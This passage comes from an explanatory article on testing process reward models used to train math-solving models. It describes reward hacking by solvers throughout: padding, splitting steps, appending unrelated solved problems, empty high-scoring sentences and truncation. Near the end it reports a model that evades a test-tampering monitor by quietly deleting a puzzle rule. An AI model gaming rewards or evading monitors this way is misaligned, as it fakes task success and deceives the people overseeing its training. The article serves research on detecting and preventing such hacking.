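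| Growing distance from the starting model | Solutions unlike those the scorer learned from | Ordinary learning |

These signs can appear early. When Tan and colleagues trained a solver on process marks alone, its solutions started getting longer about 300 updates before accuracy collapsed. But step counts and lengths would probably not have exposed the loan agent that conveyed nationality through its tone.

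The usual measure of distance is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. For text that the current policy writes, it is the average of

log(probability under the current policy / probability under the starting model).

If the policy always gives a reply that the starting model would have given once in a million attempts, its distance from the starting model is log(1,000,000), or about 13.8. Tiwari and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Coste and colleagues that linked over-optimisation of a reward model to movement away from its training data. A large distance is therefore a reason to look more closely at the solutions, but a policy that has learned a great deal will also be far from the starting model.

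### Testing the scorer on stored solutions

Developers can test a scorer before using it in training by changing finished solutions in ways that don't improve them and checking whether the reward rises. The padded-solution experiments did this by adding filler, and the same method works for splitting steps or cutting a solution short.

The test has to combine the scores in the same way as the planned training run. Here is a made-up solution whose steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, assuming that the scores of the remaining steps don't change:

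| Edit | Sum | Average | Minimum | Last step only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 0.70 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Add a filler line scoring 0.9 at the start | 3.0 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Delete the last step | 1.7 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Padding a solution raises the sum and the average of its step scores, while truncating it lifts every aggregate except the sum. A developer who tested only for padding would wrongly conclude that the minimum was safe, and would not expect the solver to stop before the answer.

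Tests like these catch only the edits someone thinks to try. Rahman and colleagues' solver learned to append an unrelated solved problem, which a list of padding, splitting and truncation would not have included.

Stored solutions can also show whether attempts with higher step scores are still more likely to be right, but the comparison should be between attempts at the same problem. Suppose a scorer rates ten attempts at an easy problem and ten at a hard one. It gives 0.9 to every attempt at the easy problem, where nine are right, and 0.3 to every attempt at the hard problem, where one is right. If we pick one right and one wrong attempt at random from all twenty, the right one has the higher score 90 percent of the time, counting ties as half. Within either problem the figure is 50 percent, no better than chance. GRPO compares only attempts at the same problem, so these scores would give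 it no training signal.

The check is worth repeating on fresh attempts during training, because a scorer that ranked the original solver's attempts accurately may not do so for the trained solver's. The check also needs problems that the solver sometimes solves and sometimes fails.

This test's main weakness is that a right answer can come from faulty steps. A good PRM should give such a solution a low score, but the test would count that against the PRM. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) makes the same objection to judging PRMs by best-of-N selection.

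### Completing a solution from before and after a step

A developer can check whether a highly scored step made progress by estimating its advantage, which is how much the step changes the chance of reaching the right answer. A model with fixed weights completes the solution many times from just before the step and many times from just after it. If the step scored 0.95 but the model reaches the right answer in 6 of 20 completions from each point, the solver earned a high reward for no measurable progress.

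One result like this proves little, because at a success rate of 30 percent, the difference between two sets of 20 completions has a standard error of about 14 points. A step that raised the rate from 30 to 45 percent could easily appear to have had no effect.

The test is more useful for judging the scorer as a whole. Averaging over 200 highly scored steps reduces the standard error of the difference to about 1 point and takes 8,000 completions. The same test can then be run on 200 steps with low scores. If both groups raise the chance of success by the same amount, the scorer isn't measuring progress.

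This test catches padding, plans that lead nowhere and needless restatements, because they don't change the success rate much. It misses unsound steps that happen to lead to the right answer. Zhang and colleagues point out that the model completing the solution can reach the right answer after a wrong step, or a wrong answer after a correct one, and *SCAN* (2025) describes the resulting estimates as considerably noisy.

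The result also depends on which model writes the continuations. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that labels made from one model's continuations don't transfer well to steps written by other models. Keeping the model frozen makes measurements from different stages of training comparable, but a solver may learn methods that its starting version can't continue, and useful steps would then appear to make no progress.

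The continuation test can identify steps that a scorer overrates, but it doesn't explain why. In *Causal Reward Adjustment*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in the PRM's internal activations. In one of their examples, a PRM gave a score of 0.973 to a step that required x to be both at least 5 and at most −5.

They trained *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then compared ordinary steps with steps that people had labelled as wrong but highly scored, and picked out the features whose activity differed most. To correct a score, they took an equal-weight average of the scores that the process reward model (PRM) would give with the feature present and with it absent.

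This improved answers on GSM8K and MATH when the PRM guided a search, and intervening on random features had little effect. But the method needs access to the PRM's activations and a set of labelled mistakes. Song and colleagues also left the solver unchanged, so they didn't test whether a solver in training would find errors that involve other features.

### Altered solutions and trial training

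*Reward Under Attack*, by Tiwari and colleagues, uses both altered solutions and a trial training run. For its benchmark, PRM-BiasBench, GPT-4o altered existing solutions or their questions in eight ways. Four of the alterations leave the mathematics unchanged, so they should barely affect the score. The other four should lower the score because they change or remove the question or add an unjustified assumption to the reasoning.

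The researchers tested two PRMs with 7 billion parameters. Skywork's estimates the chance of success after each step, so they took its score for the last step. Qwen's looks for mistakes, so they took its lowest step score. These are the average changes:

| Alteration | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make them wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Make them more concise | −0.01 | −0.04 |
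| Reorder text within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Substitute an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add an unjustified assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Wording had almost no effect on the scores, which is reassuring. The larger problem is that both PRMs often gave high scores to a solution that answered a different question.

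Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current process reward models (PRMs) are "fluency detectors" rather than "reasoning verifiers". That is too strong for Qwen's PRM, because its score fell by 0.85 when the numbers in the question were changed, even though the solution was as fluent as before. The paper also says Skywork's PRM is better than Qwen's at detecting an unrelated question, but the averages favour Qwen's.

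A small drop is not always a mistake, either. The paper's example of an unjustified assumption is a clause, added to a solution about remainders, that assumes a and b are both greater than 20. The calculation after that clause may still be right.

The single empty sentence described earlier came from the trial run with Qwen's PRM. The researchers also trained the same small solver on the same 2024 AIME problems with scores from a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM as the only reward. The average reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3 to 4 percent, or about one problem in 30.

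The flat accuracy is weak evidence by itself because these problems were far too hard for the solver. Even a perfect scorer might not have raised accuracy much. A fairer test would use problems that the solver gets right perhaps a third of the time, so that accuracy could rise or fall.

Other parts of the result are more convincing. Skywork's scores are supposed to estimate the chance of success, so an average above 0.8 should mean at least four answers in five are right. But the scores overstated the success rate more than twentyfold, no matter how weak the solver was at the start. The empty sentence is also clear evidence of exploitation, since nobody would mistake it for early progress.

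### How much of the gain was style?

Tiwari and colleagues also wanted to know what the solver had learned from Skywork's PRM. They had its solutions to 2025 AIME problems rephrased, with instructions to keep the mathematics the same, and scored them again. The average scores were:

| Solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Untrained solver | 0.246 |
| Trained solver | 0.641 |
| Trained solver, rephrased | 0.472 |

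Training raised the score from 0.246 to 0.641, a gain of 0.395. Rephrasing lowered it to 0.472, a drop of 0.169. The researchers attribute this drop, 43 percent of the gain, to style.

The calculation assumes that rephrasing changes only style, but rephrasing could also drop a detail, blur an argument or introduce a mistake, any of which might lower the score. Rephrasing the untrained solver's solutions would have been a useful control. If their score had fallen by 0.05, for example, the share of the gain due to style would be closer to 30 percent, because some of the drop would have nothing to do with training.

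The other 57 percent, which remains after rephrasing, may not reflect better reasoning either. It could include credit for elaborate but wrong arguments that the PRM overrates in any wording. This seems likely for much of it, since accuracy is near zero.

The test suggests why altered solutions can give false reassurance. Rephrasing lowered the scores of ordinary solutions by an average of 0.02, but lowered the trained solver's scores by 0.17. These figures come from Skywork PRMs of different sizes, so they aren't strictly comparable. Still, a preference for certain phrases would hardly show up in solutions that seldom contain them, and training the solver would make those phrases common.

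Tiwari and colleagues also used optimisation to search directly for token strings that raise the scores of wrong solutions. Qwen's PRM resisted this attack, even though it failed completely in the training run.

### What ProcessBench measures

Researchers often compare PRMs on ProcessBench, which contains 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, from grade-school exercises to olympiad questions. Twelve language models wrote the solutions. For each one, the PRM has to find the earliest wrong step or conclude that there isn't one.

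People with doctoral-level training in mathematics supplied the correct labels. Three of them examined each solution, and if they disagreed, up to two more joined until three gave the same verdict. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30 percent of the solutions, mostly because the experts never agreed, so the solutions that were hardest to judge may be missing.

The score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of two accuracies. If a is the share of flawed solutions in which the PRM finds the right step, and b is the share of flawless solutions that it passes, then

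F1 = 2ab/(a + b).

A PRM that reports mistakes everywhere might have a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, which gives an F1 of 0.18. A PRM with 0.6 on both has an F1 of 0.6. F1 therefore penalises a PRM that does well on one accuracy but poorly on the other.

The benchmark also provides strong evidence that checking final answers misses bad reasoning. The experts found a wrong step in 3.5 percent of the correctly answered solutions from GSM8K and 51.8 percent of those from Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four sources.

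A high F1 means that a PRM is good at finding mistakes in ordinary solutions, but not that it is safe to train against. The solutions come from models that weren't trained to get high scores from the PRM. Zheng and colleagues also had another model redraw the step boundaries so that all solutions were divided in a similar way. This makes the comparison fairer, but it removes the differences that solvers exploit when they split or merge steps.

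ProcessBench excludes the few solutions that had a wrong answer but no wrong step. A reply that stops after a sensible opening is in this category, so a process reward model could give every such reply full marks without lowering its ProcessBench score.

The benchmark also turns each step score into a yes or no. With a threshold of 0.5, an empty line that scores 0.99 counts the same as one that scores 0.51, though the higher score gives a solver a much stronger incentive to write such a line. The benchmark also counts a correct step as correct even if it makes no progress.

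The results in *ScalePRM*, which covers the same experiments as Rahman and colleagues' *SPARK*, fit these objections. A PRM that marked each step directly had an F1 of 67.5, while one that explained its judgements first had an F1 of 65.7 but trained the more accurate solver. The difference in F1 is too small to show that better error-finding makes a worse reward. But the explaining PRM was also the one whose step scores the solver exploited by splitting steps, and its respectable F1 didn't indicate this problem.

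Gadetsky and colleagues' unsupervised PRM was hard for the mathematics models to exploit, despite its lower accuracy on ProcessBench. The PRM from *Math-Shepherd* scored only 31.5 on the same benchmark, although training on step scores had improved both solvers in that project. A trial run with the intended solver and scoring rule is better evidence than a benchmark score, provided it lasts long enough. Cheng and colleagues' PRM-only run looked stable for more than 200 steps before it collapsed.

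### Without known answers

Accuracy curves, comparisons within a problem and continuation tests all need known answers or some other reliable check, which the tasks that most need step rewards often lack. Researchers can use a second scorer instead, but it may miss the same errors as the first. The judge in the planted-bias experiment was useful because the researchers knew it lacked the planted bias.

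Agreement between attempts isn't a safe substitute for known answers if the solver also trains on that agreement. In an experiment reported in *ScalePRM*, the solver earned reward for matching the most common answer among 16 attempts. At first its accuracy kept pace with that of a solver trained on known answers, but after 150 updates it collapsed because the solver had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

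People can read a random sample of solutions, although this mostly catches common exploits. If an exploit occurs in 3 percent of attempts, a sample of 100 will contain no example of it about 5 percent of the time. If it occurs in 1 percent of attempts, that figure rises to 37 percent.

Penalising what a detector flags can also teach a model to avoid detection, as Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*. The paper behind that post, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026), demonstrates the problem with an arithmetic puzzle. Qwen3-8B had to return both a solution and the program that tested it. A monitor recognised only one form of cheating, replacing the test with one that always passed. When the researchers penalised this, the model stopped doing it, but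 in about 26 percent of attempts it removed one of the puzzle's rules from the test, which the monitor did not detect.

Their alternative, GRAFT, leaves the reward unchanged and adds two sets of new parameters to the model. Attempts that the monitor flags update only one set, while all other attempts update both. After training, the developers delete the set that learned from the flagged attempts. The model gains no reward by evading the monitor, so training doesn't favour undetected cheating over detected cheating.

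The model cheated in up to 38 percent of attempts before the deletion and in almost none afterwards. On a version of the puzzle where cheating was impossible, its solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before this training. One possible reason is that a model already earning full reward by a detected method has little to gain from discovering another.

Ward and colleagues chose environments in which penalties were known to fail, and their reinforcement learning experiments used simple monitors and tasks with a single reply. They didn't test step rewards. Deleting the parameters can remove useful skills, because ordinary attempts update them too. Undetected cheating can also survive the deletion if it has too little in common with the detected kind.
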